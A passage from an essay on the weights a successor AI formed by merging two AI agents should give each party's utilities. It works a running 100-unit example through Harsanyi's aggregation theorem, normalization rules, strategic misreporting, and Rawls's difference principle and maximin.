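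Broome considers a second argument for agreement. If you took on every characteristic of P, you would keep nothing of your own personality, so how good it would be for you to be P is just how good it is for P, and the answer is the same whoever asks. Broome accepts this but denies that everyone must therefore have the same preferences. Two rational and well-informed people can still value knowledge and wealth differently, and he doubts that there is always a fact about which life is better.

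Broome has no doubt that we can compare how well off different people are, but he thinks the comparison must rest on something other than preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find the idea of preferring one person's situation to another's less puzzling than its critics supposed, but they too conclude that it is not a promising way to defend the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

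Harsanyi's defenders could instead start from a direct measure of how well off each party is, on which all observers might agree. Mongin warns that the result would then no longer be a theorem about preferences, so they would need separate arguments for using expected utility and for the probabilities they chose. P and Q would also have to accept the measure before they could derive one agreed pair of weights from an equal chance of being either party.

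## Equal weights in which units?

With equal weights, P got 75 units and Q got 25, but only because the observer accepted both utility functions on the scales we first gave them, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Doubling Q's numbers, so that its utility is 2√(1 − s), changes none of its choices, but a successor with equal weights then maximizes:

s + 2√(1 − s)

Moving a little more to P raises the first term at a rate of 1 and lowers the second at a rate of 1/√(1 − s), which is at least 1. The successor therefore gains nothing by giving units to P, so it gives all 100 to Q.

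Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best, also depends on the scale. Moving units to the party with lower utility raises the minimum, so maximin makes the two utilities equal. On the original scales, s = √(1 − s), or s² + s − 1 = 0, so s = 0.618 and Q gets 38.2 units. If Q's numbers are doubled, s = 2√(1 − s), or s² + 4s − 4 = 0, so s = 0.828 and Q gets only 17.2 units.

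| Q's utility | Units for Q with equal weights | Units for Q under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| ½√(1 − s) | 6.25 | 61.0 |
| √(1 − s) | 25 | 38.2 |
| 2√(1 − s) | 100 | 17.2 |

Expressing Q's utilities in larger numbers makes a sum favor Q more, because Q seems to gain more from each unit, but makes maximin favor Q less, because Q seems better off already.

Maximin also requires the agents' utilities to share a zero point. Adding 0.5 to Q's utility doesn't change the equal-weight division, but it cuts Q's share under maximin from 38.2 units to 13.4.

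### Do expected-utility numbers measure well-being?

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorems concern the numbers that describe choices among gambles, while utilitarianism concerns how well off people are. Weymark later stated the objection formally. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he says it rests on the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory only ranks options, whereas utilitarianism needs a measure of how much better one option is than another.

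Suppose that Q's well-being is the square of its utility, so it equals 1 − s. This measure ranks every division as Q does, though its averages don't predict Q's choices among gambles. The total well-being of P and Q is then s + (1 − s) = 1 for every division, so a utilitarian would have no preference among them. Harsanyi's sum is still highest when P gets 75 units and Q gets 25, because it adds P's well-being to the square root of Q's, whereas a utilitarian would add the two well-being levels.

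Greaves separates this problem from the problem of comparing different people. Even if utility measures well-being correctly within each person, one person's unit may represent more well-being than another's. Greaves accepts this second criticism and concludes that Harsanyi's theorems support at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Greaves defends Harsanyi on the first problem. She agrees that he failed to grasp Sen's point, but thinks the point has too little content to be a real objection. She argues that before the 1940s people used "well-being" without settling exactly how to measure differences in it. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we know whether "twice as big" refers to the sides, the faces or the volume. Harsanyi gave "well-being" an exact meaning that fitted earlier usage, then showed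 that, given his premises, weighted utilitarianism is true in that sense.

Critics could answer by describing a separate scale. Greaves considers counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measuring a physical basis of happiness, such as how often certain neurons fire. She sees no reason to think that equal steps on such a scale would matter equally. A scale based on gambles at least reflects how much each difference matters. Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse offered a related defense of the gamble-based scale. Weymark agreed that it identified a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but did not think it gave a compelling ethical reason to use that scale.

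P and Q can avoid part of this dispute. If they care about factories and not about anyone's well-being, they can agree that the successor should satisfy their preferences. They still need a common unit, and Greaves's defense doesn't provide one.

### Four ways to choose the unit

A normalization is a rule that fixes the unit of each party's utility function. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) points out that choosing these units is the same task as choosing the weights. So a normalization needs an argument for its fairness, just as a set of weights does.

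Four proposals give these results in the running example:

| Rule | What it makes equal | Units for P | Units for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The distance between each party's best and worst outcomes | 75 | 25 |
| Equal dictatorships | Each party's loss if the other has full control instead | 75 | 25 |
| Variance | How much each party's utility varies across the options | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Equal gains | Each party's gain over having no deal | 61.8 | 38.2 |

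The variance result assumes that every division is equally likely to be an option. The equal-gains result uses the original scales and a fallback of 0 for both parties.

### Range normalization

Range normalization sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1:

Normalized utility = (utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

Adding up the normalized utilities gives a rule called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it by weakening the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining people's rankings. Arrow had proved that no rule can meet all of his conditions, one of which is that a group's ranking of two options must depend only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens relaxed this condition so that strength of preference could count. They reasoned that we can tell how strongly someone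 prefers one option to another only by comparing both with further options. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the weakened conditions.

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) reach the same rule by adding one premise to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. They measure strength of preference in probabilities. Q finds 25 units as good as a 50% chance of everything, and 4 units as good as a 20% chance, so its preference for 25 units over 4 has a strength of 0.3. Their premise is that if two parties have opposite preferences of equal strength, and nobody else cares, the successor must be indifferent.

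P prefers having all 100 units to Q having them, and Q prefers the reverse. Each preference has the maximum strength of 1, so the successor must be indifferent between the two outcomes. P's weight times 1 must then equal Q's weight times 1, so the weights are equal.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that preferences alone don't require measuring strength this way, and they call their own arguments for it contentious. Their rule treats all parties as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't.

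Oesterheld gives two cases in which a party would have no reason to accept range normalization. In one, a millionaire and a beggar with different goals agree to a compromise that counts them equally. The millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return, so she would do better without a deal.

In the other case, the two agents have equal resources. The first wants to bring about a state that is very rarely attainable, and hardly minds what happens otherwise. The second divides all states into good and bad, and most decisions affect the chance of a good one. Suppose a typical decision could raise the first agent's normalized utility by 0.001 or the second's by 0.05. The successor would side with the second agent almost every time. The first agent would give up its share of control over ordinary decisions and get little help with its main aim, because the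 chance to achieve it hardly ever comes.

### Equal dictatorships

The economist Uzi Segal proposed in 2000 that we should treat all dictatorships as equally bad. As Karni and Weymark describe the setting, a society chooses among gambles over ways of dividing a bundle of resources, and the size of the bundle can vary. For P and Q, the rule requires the successor to be indifferent between full control by P and full control by Q:

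P's weight × (P's utility if P rules − P's utility if Q rules) = Q's weight × (Q's utility if Q rules − Q's utility if P rules)

The idea is easy to defend from behind the veil of ignorance, where nobody knows who the dictator would be. In the running example, each party's worst outcome is that the other gets everything, so the rule gives the same weights as range normalization.

The two rules differ if something even worse could happen. Suppose the successor could also destroy something Q already owns, which would give Q a utility of −1. Q's range doubles, so range normalization halves Q's weight relative to P's. The mere possibility of destruction reduces Q's share from 25 units to 6.25, even though nobody wants it to happen. Q keeps its 25 units under equal dictatorships.

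The dictatorship rule gives stranger results when the parties' goals overlap. Suppose Q would get 0.9 of its maximum utility even if P had full control, while P would get nothing if Q had full control. Q stands to lose only 0.1, so the rule gives Q's utility ten times the weight of P's. Losing a tenth of its maximum utility then counts as much for Q as losing everything does for P. Objecting that Q has less at stake requires a comparison between P's utility and Q's, which the rule was supposed to provide.

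The range and equal dictatorships rules also depend on how much there is to divide. If the successor controlled 400 units, both rules would give P 300 and Q 100. But if the parties fixed equal weights while there were only 100 units, and the successor later acquired 300 more, it would give all 300 to P, because once Q has 25 units, another unit adds more to P's utility than to Q's.

The successor could recalculate the weights for every decision, but MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that rules of this kind can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. They recommend normalizing once, across all the decisions that might arise, with each counted in proportion to its probability. P and Q would therefore have to agree in advance on which decisions their successor was likely to face.

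### Equal variance

MacAskill and colleagues argue for a normalization based on variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they intend the method for comparisons between people as well. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalization, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth. This would be so even if her confidence in the ban on lying were only 0.000001%.

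Range normalization looks only at the two extremes. Variance takes account of every option:

Normalized utility = (utility − average utility) / standard deviation

Suppose Oesterheld's agent with one rare aim has a utility of 1 in 1% of options and about 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an agent that finds half of all options good and half bad. Dividing each agent's utility by its standard deviation gives the first agent's utility five times as much influence as it has under range normalization. This helps it in the rare decisions about its main aim, though it may still lose most of the ordinary ones.

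MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that equal variance gives everyone an equal say, one of which is geometric. If there are three options, a utility function is a point in three-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each option. If a party is indifferent among all options, its point has equal coordinates and the party has no influence on the choice. All such points lie on a line. The farther a party's point is from that line, the more influence the party has, and this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its utilities. The result depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, the same argument supports range normalization.

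The other argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose we give a party slightly more weight without knowing what the other parties want. The chance that this changes the choice between two options, and the party's gain if it does, are both proportional to the difference between the party's utilities for those options. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of that difference, and averaging these squares over pairs of options gives a measure of variance. If we care about how often a party changes the decision rather than how much it gains, the argument supports a different measure of spread.

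Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best. Sen had once suggested another scale as a reason for doubting that range normalization is uniquely fair. His scale amounts to equalizing the distance from the worst option to the average. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we shouldn't equalize the distance from the average to the best. If all divisions are equally likely, Q would get 14 units under Sen's scale and 56 under Sepielli's. MacAskill and colleagues reject both scales because they treat a theory with a few terrible options differently from its mirror image, which has a few wonderful ones.

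The variance rule needs a probability for each option, and the probabilities chosen can change the result. If every division of the 100 units is equally likely, the standard deviations are 0.289 for P and 0.236 for Q. Q's numbers then count 1.22 times as much as P's, and Q gets 37.5 units. If the weights are instead calculated from only two options, full control by P and full control by Q, each with a probability of one-half, the standard deviations are equal and the weights would give Q 25 units.

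Irrelevant options can also change the weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe Abdullah, who must choose between four grant proposals. He is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans. If he gives both views equal weight and uses range normalization, the proposals have these totals:

| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals matter | Value if only humans matter | Total without the rat research | Total with the rat research |
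|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Migraine research that harms rats | −50 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Neither view favors the rat research, yet adding it to the options makes Abdullah switch from fighting the disease to giving out cash. The −50 widens the range of values on the view that animals matter, so the differences between the other proposals shrink on that view once the values are rescaled. Variance normalization produces the same switch if all the proposals are equally likely.

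Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options on the Pareto frontier, which would exclude the rat research. For two parties, range normalization on the frontier gives the same weights as equal dictatorships, because each party's worst point on the frontier is the other's best. The Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the parties' gains, requires no common unit.

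### Equal gains over no deal

None of these three rules takes account of what the parties would get without a merger. Oesterheld prefers weights that make a compromise equally attractive to everyone. He has in mind agents who can't communicate but reason alike, so that each has reason to help the others if this makes it more likely that they will help in return. His simplest version of the rule requires the following quantity to be the same for each party:

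Expected utility with the compromise − expected utility without it

Suppose the alternative is the war, which P has a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 0.6 to P and 0.4 to Q. Their gains over war are equal when s − 0.6 = √(1 − s) − 0.4. P gets 72.5 units and Q gets 27.5, and each gains about 0.12.

The formula still compares P's utility with Q's. Oesterheld argues that a mistaken comparison does less harm here than in an ordinary sum, because everyone still gains. Doubling Q's utilities changes the division only to 76.6 units for P and 23.4 for Q. However we scale the utilities, P gets between 60 and 84 units, and both parties prefer this to war.

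Oesterheld considers several changes to the formula. One is to compare the full compromise with one that a single party stays out of, instead of with no compromise at all. Another is to make each party's gains proportional to the resources it contributes, since an agent whose goals are already common among the others may gain nothing by joining. He leaves the choice to further research.

The equal-gains rule makes it easier to get the stronger party to agree, but it also rewards strength. If P builds more weapons and becomes more likely to win the war, its share rises too. The impartial observer ignores such advantages, so someone who justifies equal weights by the veil of ignorance can't simply use equal gains to choose the units.

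### How a party could gain by lying

Each rule depends on the parties' utilities, and a party may do better by misreporting its own. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about such methods, any normalization that always leads to a Pareto outcome is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one party a dictator.

If the successor simply added up the numbers it was given, Q could take everything by doubling its own. Range normalization prevents this, because doubling every number also doubles the range. But P could still lie about its attitude to gambles by claiming that it has no use for fewer than 99 units. If P gets 99 units, the normalized total is 1 + √0.01 = 1.1. If P gets fewer, the total is at most 1. The successor therefore gives P 99 units, instead of the 75 P would have received by telling the truth.

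Q could get 99 units from an honest P with the same lie. If both lied, the successor could satisfy only one of them and would assign no value to a compromise.

Under range normalization, a party can also gain by hiding what it fears. If the successor could destroy something Q owns, Q could claim not to mind and raise its share from 6.25 units back to 25. But the successor might believe Q and destroy the property to help P.

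Under the equal-dictatorship rule, Q gains nothing by hiding this fear, but P's claim to need 99 units still works just as well, because the claim doesn't change how P values having everything or nothing.

The same claim is even more effective under variance normalization. If all divisions are equally likely, P's reported utility is 0 for 99% of them, so its standard deviation is about 0.1. After normalization, 99 units are worth about 10 to P, while all 100 are worth 4.2 to Q. The successor would give P the 99 units even if Q's weight were twice P's. The rule gives more influence to an agent with one rarely attainable aim, so other agents have a reason to pretend they have such an aim.

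Under equal gains, a party benefits by seeming to gain little from the deal. If the rule used the scales as reported and both fallbacks were 0, Q could halve its reported numbers and get 61 units instead of 38.2. A party can also exaggerate its fallback. If P convinced Q that the war was worth 0.7 to it instead of 0.6, P would get 77.5 units instead of 72.5. But if P claimed the war was worth more than 0.84, no division would seem acceptable to both sides, and P might have to fight a war it would have preferred to avoid.

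## What Rawls's parties would choose, and the weights it implies

None of these lies would help a party that didn't know its own goals. Harsanyi's observer knows what P and Q want, but not which one it will be. In the original position, the imagined situation in which Rawls has people choose principles of justice, the parties don't know their own goals or anyone else's.

### What the parties know

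The parties don't know their class, talents, strength, intelligence, aims in life or attitude to risk. They also don't know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to, but they do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Rawls gives them no basis for estimating the odds of being any particular person, and his summary of the original position leaves out the principle of insufficient reason, which would have made the odds equal.

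The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls this a thick veil of ignorance and Harsanyi's a thin one. One argument for the thick veil is that people's desires come partly from the institutions they grew up with. If a segregated society teaches people racial prejudice, an observer behind a thin veil counts their prejudiced preferences along with everyone else's. Parties behind a thick veil can judge the institutions without accepting the desires those institutions produced.

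The parties must compare principles without knowing their own aims, so Rawls has them seek primary goods, which he takes every rational person to want whatever else they want. Examples are liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and self-respect. Each party tries to get as much of these goods as it can and doesn't envy what others get.

Since the parties all have the same information and reason the same way, one party chosen at random could decide for all. Bargaining is impossible because no party knows which principles favor it, so none can hold out for them.

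Rawls contrasts this with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite's analysis of how Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, should divide up the evenings on which each can play. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, and Luke prefers silence, so Matthew has the stronger threat. Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls replies that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same analysis would let him drum as often as he liked. In Rawls's view, dividing things according to the power to threaten isn't a conception of justice. He would say the same of merger weights based on who would win a war.

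### What they choose

The parties choose principles for what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social institutions. He argues that they would agree on these principles, in this order:

1. Everyone has the same basic liberties, as extensive as possible.
2. Everyone has a fair chance at positions and offices.
3. Inequalities in primary goods are allowed only if they benefit the worst-off. This is the difference principle.

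The order is strict, so no economic gain can justify giving some people less liberty. Raising the total of everyone's advantages comes after all three.

The argument for the difference principle begins with equal shares. A party behind the veil can't reasonably expect more than an equal share and has no reason to accept less. But if some inequality would make everyone better off, a party without envy has no reason to refuse it. Rawls says that those who gain least have a kind of veto, because those who gain more must be able to justify their gains to them.

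### Four different rules

People often use the word "maximin" for several rules that can give different answers.

Maximin is first of all a rule for individual choice. Rawls illustrates it with a decision whose results, in hundreds of dollars, depend on unknown circumstances:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
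| Third | −5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects the third decision, which can lose at most $500. If the circumstances were equally likely, the other two would each average $433, and the third $300. The example doesn't show whether a chooser behind the veil should be this cautious.

Maximin can also rank divisions by the utility of the worse-off party, but it may then rank very different results equally. Suppose 9 units give Q a utility of 0.3 and Q has no use for more. If Q gets its 9 units, the lower utility is 0.3 whether P gets the other 91 or gets only 30 and the successor destroys 61. Leximin breaks such ties by the utility of the next-worst-off party, so it gives P all 91.

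The difference principle compares the prospects of people in typical social positions, such as unskilled workers, instead of named individuals, and it measures those prospects in primary goods instead of utilities. Rawls avoided calling it maximin, partly because the name suggests that his main argument depends on an extreme fear of risk. He also stated a version that breaks ties as leximin does, but he thought real societies would hardly ever need it, because he expected that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there would be some way to help the worst-off too.

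### The weights these rules imply

Units of resources are the closest thing to primary goods in the running example, since P and Q can each use them for whatever they want. When the total is fixed at 100, one party can have more only if the other has less, so the difference principle requires an equal split. Applying maximin to utilities instead gives P 61.8 units and Q 38.2, as before.

A weighted sum can reach either division. Rearranging the earlier formula for the successor's choice gives the weight that each division requires on the original scales:

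weight on P = 1 / (1 + 2 × Q's utility)

| Rule | Units for P | Units for Q | P's utility | Q's utility | Weight on P | Weight on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's observer | 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximin on utilities | 61.8 | 38.2 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.447 | 0.553 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.414 | 0.586 |

The equal split leaves P with lower utility than Q, while maximin on utilities gives Q fewer units than P, so the two rules protect different parties. Rawls's parties couldn't use maximin on utilities, because the veil hides the utility functions.

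If the alternative to merging were the war that P has a 60% chance of winning, 61.8 units would be just enough for P to accept, and P would refuse 50. According to Fleurbaey and colleagues, Harsanyi similarly argued that giving absolute priority to a society's worst-off would lead to extreme redistribution and might even start a civil war. They answer that economists have often used maximin to design taxes without getting extreme results, because people respond to incentives and this protects the wealthy. A merger with a fixed stock of resources has no such incentives, so redistribution would continue until full equality.

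### Why the weights can't be fixed in advance

The weights of 0.447 and 0.553 give the maximin division only when there are 100 units to divide. If we keep the same utility formulas but change the total, the weights change too:

| Total units | Utility of each party under maximin | Units for P | Units for Q | Weight on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.21 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 61.8 | 38.2 | 0.45 |
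| 400 | 1.56 | 156.2 | 243.8 | 0.24 |

Q gains less and less from each extra unit, so the successor must raise Q's weight as the total grows to keep Q's utility equal to P's. If the weights stayed at 0.447 and 0.553 when the total rose from 100 to 400, all 300 extra units would go to P, just as they did with equal weights, and P's utility would be almost six times Q's. The weight on P that gives an equal split of the units also falls, from 0.41 with 100 units to 0.26 with 400.

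The parties could tell the successor to apply maximin directly, without weights, but then the result depends on when it applies the rule. Suppose the total will be 100 or 400 units, with equal probability. If the successor waits until it knows the total, each party's utility will be 0.62 or 1.56, an average of 1.09. If it instead chooses a plan before it knows the total, to maximize the lower expected utility, it gives Q everything if there are 100 units, and gives P about 230 and Q about 170 if there are 400. Each party's expected utility is then 1.15.

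Both parties prefer the plan, but the successor must stick to it. If the total turns out to be 100, P gets nothing, and a successor that applied maximin again at that point would break the plan. A successor that maximized a weighted sum, with 0.28 on P and 0.72 on Q, would choose the same plan and follow it without reconsidering.

This example draws on a theorem by the economist Roger Myerson, from *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981). A rule is linear if choosing before an uncertainty is resolved gives everyone the same expected utility as choosing afterward. Myerson proves that a linear rule that always reaches the Pareto frontier must be utilitarian, so it maximizes a sum with fixed weights. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that, for two parties, the linear rules are exactly the utilitarian ones that favor equality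 when the weighted sum is tied.

Myerson's second theorem is more favorable to maximin. It replaces linearity with the weaker condition that choosing early can help the parties but never hurts them. It also requires that removing options the rule would not have chosen leaves its choice unchanged. Only utilitarian rules and egalitarian rules meet these conditions and stay on the frontier. Egalitarian rules equalize the parties' utilities on some scale. P and Q can therefore have a rule that always makes the worse-off party as well off as possible, or one whose results don't depend on when they choose, but usually not both.

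### When the difference principle allows inequality

So far, anything one party gained was a loss for the other. Rawls had a different situation in mind. He thought that higher pay for entrepreneurs might make an economy productive enough to raise the wages of unskilled workers. Something similar could happen in a merger if the machines the successor builds for P's goals also produce materials for Q's. Suppose these are the only options:

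| Units for P | Units for Q | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 70 | 57 | 127 |
| 90 | 60 | 150 |
| 110 | 55 | 165 |

The difference principle selects 90 for P and 60 for Q because this gives Q, the worse-off party, as much as it can get. Both parties get more than they would from any feasible equal split. The 150 units can't be divided evenly to give Q 75, because the total is that large only when P gets 90.

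Rawls would call 70 and 57 just, though not the best arrangement, because P's advantage helps Q but could help it more. He would call 110 and 55 unjust, because P has so much that reducing its share would help Q. Harsanyi's observer, using equal weights on the original scales, would choose 110 and 55, since P's gain of 0.2 over the 90/60 division is much larger than Q's loss of 0.03.

A weighted sum ranks 90/60 above 110/55 only if the weight on P is below about 0.14. That is much lower than the 0.41 the difference principle corresponded to when the total was fixed at 100, even though P now gets more units than before and more than Q.

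### What maximin needs to know

Maximin on utilities needs a common zero and a common unit, but it ignores how much better off one party is than the other. If we squared both utilities, the two would still be equal when P gets 61.8 units, so maximin would give the same answer. The equal-weight sum would then be highest when one party gets everything.

The difference principle requires even less. Rawls points out that once we know who has the fewest primary goods, we only need to know which arrangements that person prefers. Finding that person is easy when there is only one resource, or when one party has more of everything. If P had more metal and Q had more energy, we would first have to decide how much metal is worth a unit of energy. Rawls admits that weighting the goods relies partly on intuition.

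None of these rules needs probabilities. When Harsanyi's observer had a 60% chance of being P instead of 50%, P's share rose from 75 units to 88.9. Under maximin, P gets 61.8 units whatever the chances are. P also wouldn't gain by copying itself before the merger. Both copies would get the same utility from whatever the successor did for P's goals, so the same division would still maximize the lowest utility. Under an equal split of resources, copying could help P, because its two copies could claim two of three shares.

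### The party that is almost impossible to satisfy

Suppose P merges with an agent R instead of Q. Each agent's utility rises by the same amount with every unit it gets, but on the common scale they have accepted, all 100 units are worth 1 to P and only 0.01 to R. Maximin gives R 99 units and P one, leaving each with a utility of about 0.01. Compared with P receiving all 100 units, P loses 0.99 in utility and R gains about 0.01.

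Only weights of about 0.01 for P and 0.99 for R allow this result, and even they don't require it. With these weights, every way of dividing the 100 units gives the same weighted sum, so the successor would need a separate rule to break the tie. Equal weights, by contrast, give P everything, and in general they let a party that gains far more from each unit than the others take nearly all the resources.

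One response is to reject the scale and use range normalization, which would give P's and R's utilities the same form, so maximin would give them 50 units each. But this doesn't help with an agent that has no use for fewer than 99 units. Its normalized utility is 1 if it gets them and 0 if it doesn't, so maximin would give it 99 units and leave P with one. If the successor could toss a coin to decide whether to serve this agent or P, each would have an expected utility of about 0.5.

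Rawls discusses a version of the problem in which the difference principle forbids giving a billion dollars to the better-off because the worst-off would lose a penny. He agrees that this would be strange, but replies that such cases don't arise in a real society. Equal liberties, fair opportunities and a competitive economy keep inequalities from growing so large, and no one can move wealth freely between people. This reply doesn't work for a merger, because the successor can divide its resources between P and R in any proportion.

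Primary goods provide a better reply. The difference principle applies to what people have to work with, not how satisfied they are, so R would get 50 units and no compensation for being hard to please. Rawls assumes that people can adjust their aims to fit their circumstances, which is less plausible for an agent with fixed goals. Whether his account can include such agents depends on more than how we measure their shares.

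### Is a merger a constitution or a contract?

Rawls limits his principles to the basic structure of a single society. He warns that they may not suit private associations or contracts, and that the law of nations may need different principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* contrasts this with utilitarianism, which applies one principle to everything from individual acts to international relations. A follower of Rawls, unlike a follower of Harsanyi, therefore has to ask what kind of agreement a merger is.

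Taken by itself, the running example is a case Rawls explicitly excludes. He uses the term "allocative justice" for dividing a given stock of goods among particular individuals whose desires are known, when they didn't produce the goods together and have no earlier claims to them. He says that his principles don't apply to such cases, and that unless we prefer equality, it is natural to divide the goods to satisfy the most desires overall. If P and Q accept the original scales, that would mean Harsanyi's answer of 75 and 25.

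In most mergers, unlike this case, the parties would bring their own resources, so the merger would be more like a contract between two owners. On Rawls's view, the fairness of such a contract depends largely on whether the parties made it freely under just institutions. Two AIs that meet in space, or two nations that could go to war, may have no such institutions above them, so it is hard to call their agreement fair just because both accepted it.

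There is also a case for treating a large merger as a constitution. Rawls began with the basic structure of society because it affects people's whole lives from the start and they can't avoid it. A successor that controlled most of the world's resources would have effects at least as deep, and the parties couldn't easily undo the agreement. Rawls also hoped that a theory of the basic structure could be adapted to help with other questions of justice.

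If this is the reason for using the original position, though, P and Q can't be the only ones behind the veil. Everyone who would live under the successor would have an equal claim to be represented. In the *AI 2027* story, the people of the United States and China would be behind the veil along with the two AIs. An equal split between the two AIs would not satisfy the difference principle if it left those people with almost nothing.

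## How cautious a chooser behind the veil should be

The parties' choice behind the veil depends on how much risk they are willing to take, however many of them there are. In the running example, Harsanyi's observer maximizes average utility and gives P 75 units and Q 25. Maximin on the same utilities gives P 61.8 and Q 38.2, which is better for the observer if it turns out to be Q and worse if P. Rawls and Harsanyi argued over this kind of caution in the 1970s, and later writers have developed rules between maximin and maximizing average utility.

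### When maximin makes sense

Rawls himself thought maximin a poor rule for most uncertain choices. He illustrates this with two options whose payoffs depend on a number n:

| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | n |
| Second | 1/n | 1 |

Maximin selects the second option whatever n is, because that option's worst outcome, 1/n, is better than the first option's worst outcome, 0. If n is 2, this may be a sensible precaution. If n is a million, the chooser gives up a chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls agrees that following maximin becomes irrational once n is large enough.

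He argues that the rule is attractive only in situations with three features:

1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the odds.
2. The chooser cares little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could have results that the chooser would find intolerable.

Rawls thinks the original position has all three to a high degree. The veil hides the odds. His principles guarantee everyone equal liberties and a decent share of primary goods, so the parties have little reason to gamble for more. And a society that maximized average utility might restrict the religious freedom of a small minority if everyone else gained enough from it.

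Rawls later relied less on the first condition, because it raises difficult questions about the nature of probability. If the guaranteed minimum is good enough and the alternatives are bad enough, caution makes sense even for parties with some idea of the odds. He also described the parties as trustees for the citizens they represent, and argued that their caution comes from this responsibility rather than from an unusual fear of uncertainty.

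The running example fits these conditions less well. The observer can be only one of two parties, and we can give it an equal chance of being each. P values every unit equally, so if the observer turns out to be P, the units above 61.8 matter as much as the ones below. The worst outcome under Harsanyi's division is being Q, with 25 units and half of Q's maximum utility, which is hardly intolerable.

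A merger that could leave one party with nothing fits the third condition better. But the parties could prevent that outcome by guaranteeing each of them a minimum and then maximizing the average. They wouldn't need a rule that keeps helping the worse-off party however much the other loses.

### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, describes a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires catching a plane. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death in a crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi adds that people who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or get married. An expected-utility agent would weigh the risk instead. If death has a utility of 0, the dull job 0.9 and the Chicago job 1, the agent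 should fly whenever the chance of a crash is below 10%.

His other examples concern fairness between people. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. In another case, a society can use its spare resources to teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and passion for the subject, or to give a severely disabled person training that would bring only a trivial improvement. Again the difference principle favors the worse-off person, however small the benefit.

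In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) argued that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and he tried to defend the standard without using the rule. If he is right, the plane example is irrelevant to fairness, but the antibiotic and mathematics examples are still a problem for the standard. Rawls replied, in a passage Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, that the standard applies to large institutions, not to how doctors treat patients or universities treat students.

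Harsanyi found this reply inept, since he could enlarge the examples without otherwise changing them. For example, a government has to decide whether scarce medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked whether Rawls seriously believed that different moral principles apply above some particular number of people.

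A better reply for a defender of Rawls is that the difference principle compares people by their primary goods, so illness alone doesn't make the cancer patient the worst-off. But then the principle gives no guidance about who should get the drug.

Rawls also argued that sacrificing the worse-off for a larger total would violate Immanuel Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replied that we use someone as a means when we use their body or abilities for other people's purposes, and perhaps when we take their property, but not when we refuse them a resource they never owned. He added that if refusing did count, denying the first patient the antibiotic would be an even worse violation.

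In a merger, Harsanyi's reply applies directly if P and Q divide resources that neither of them owned. But if P brought most of the resources, a successor that spent them on Q's goals would be using P's property, and P could object to a large transfer under either theory.

### Can the chooser do without probabilities?

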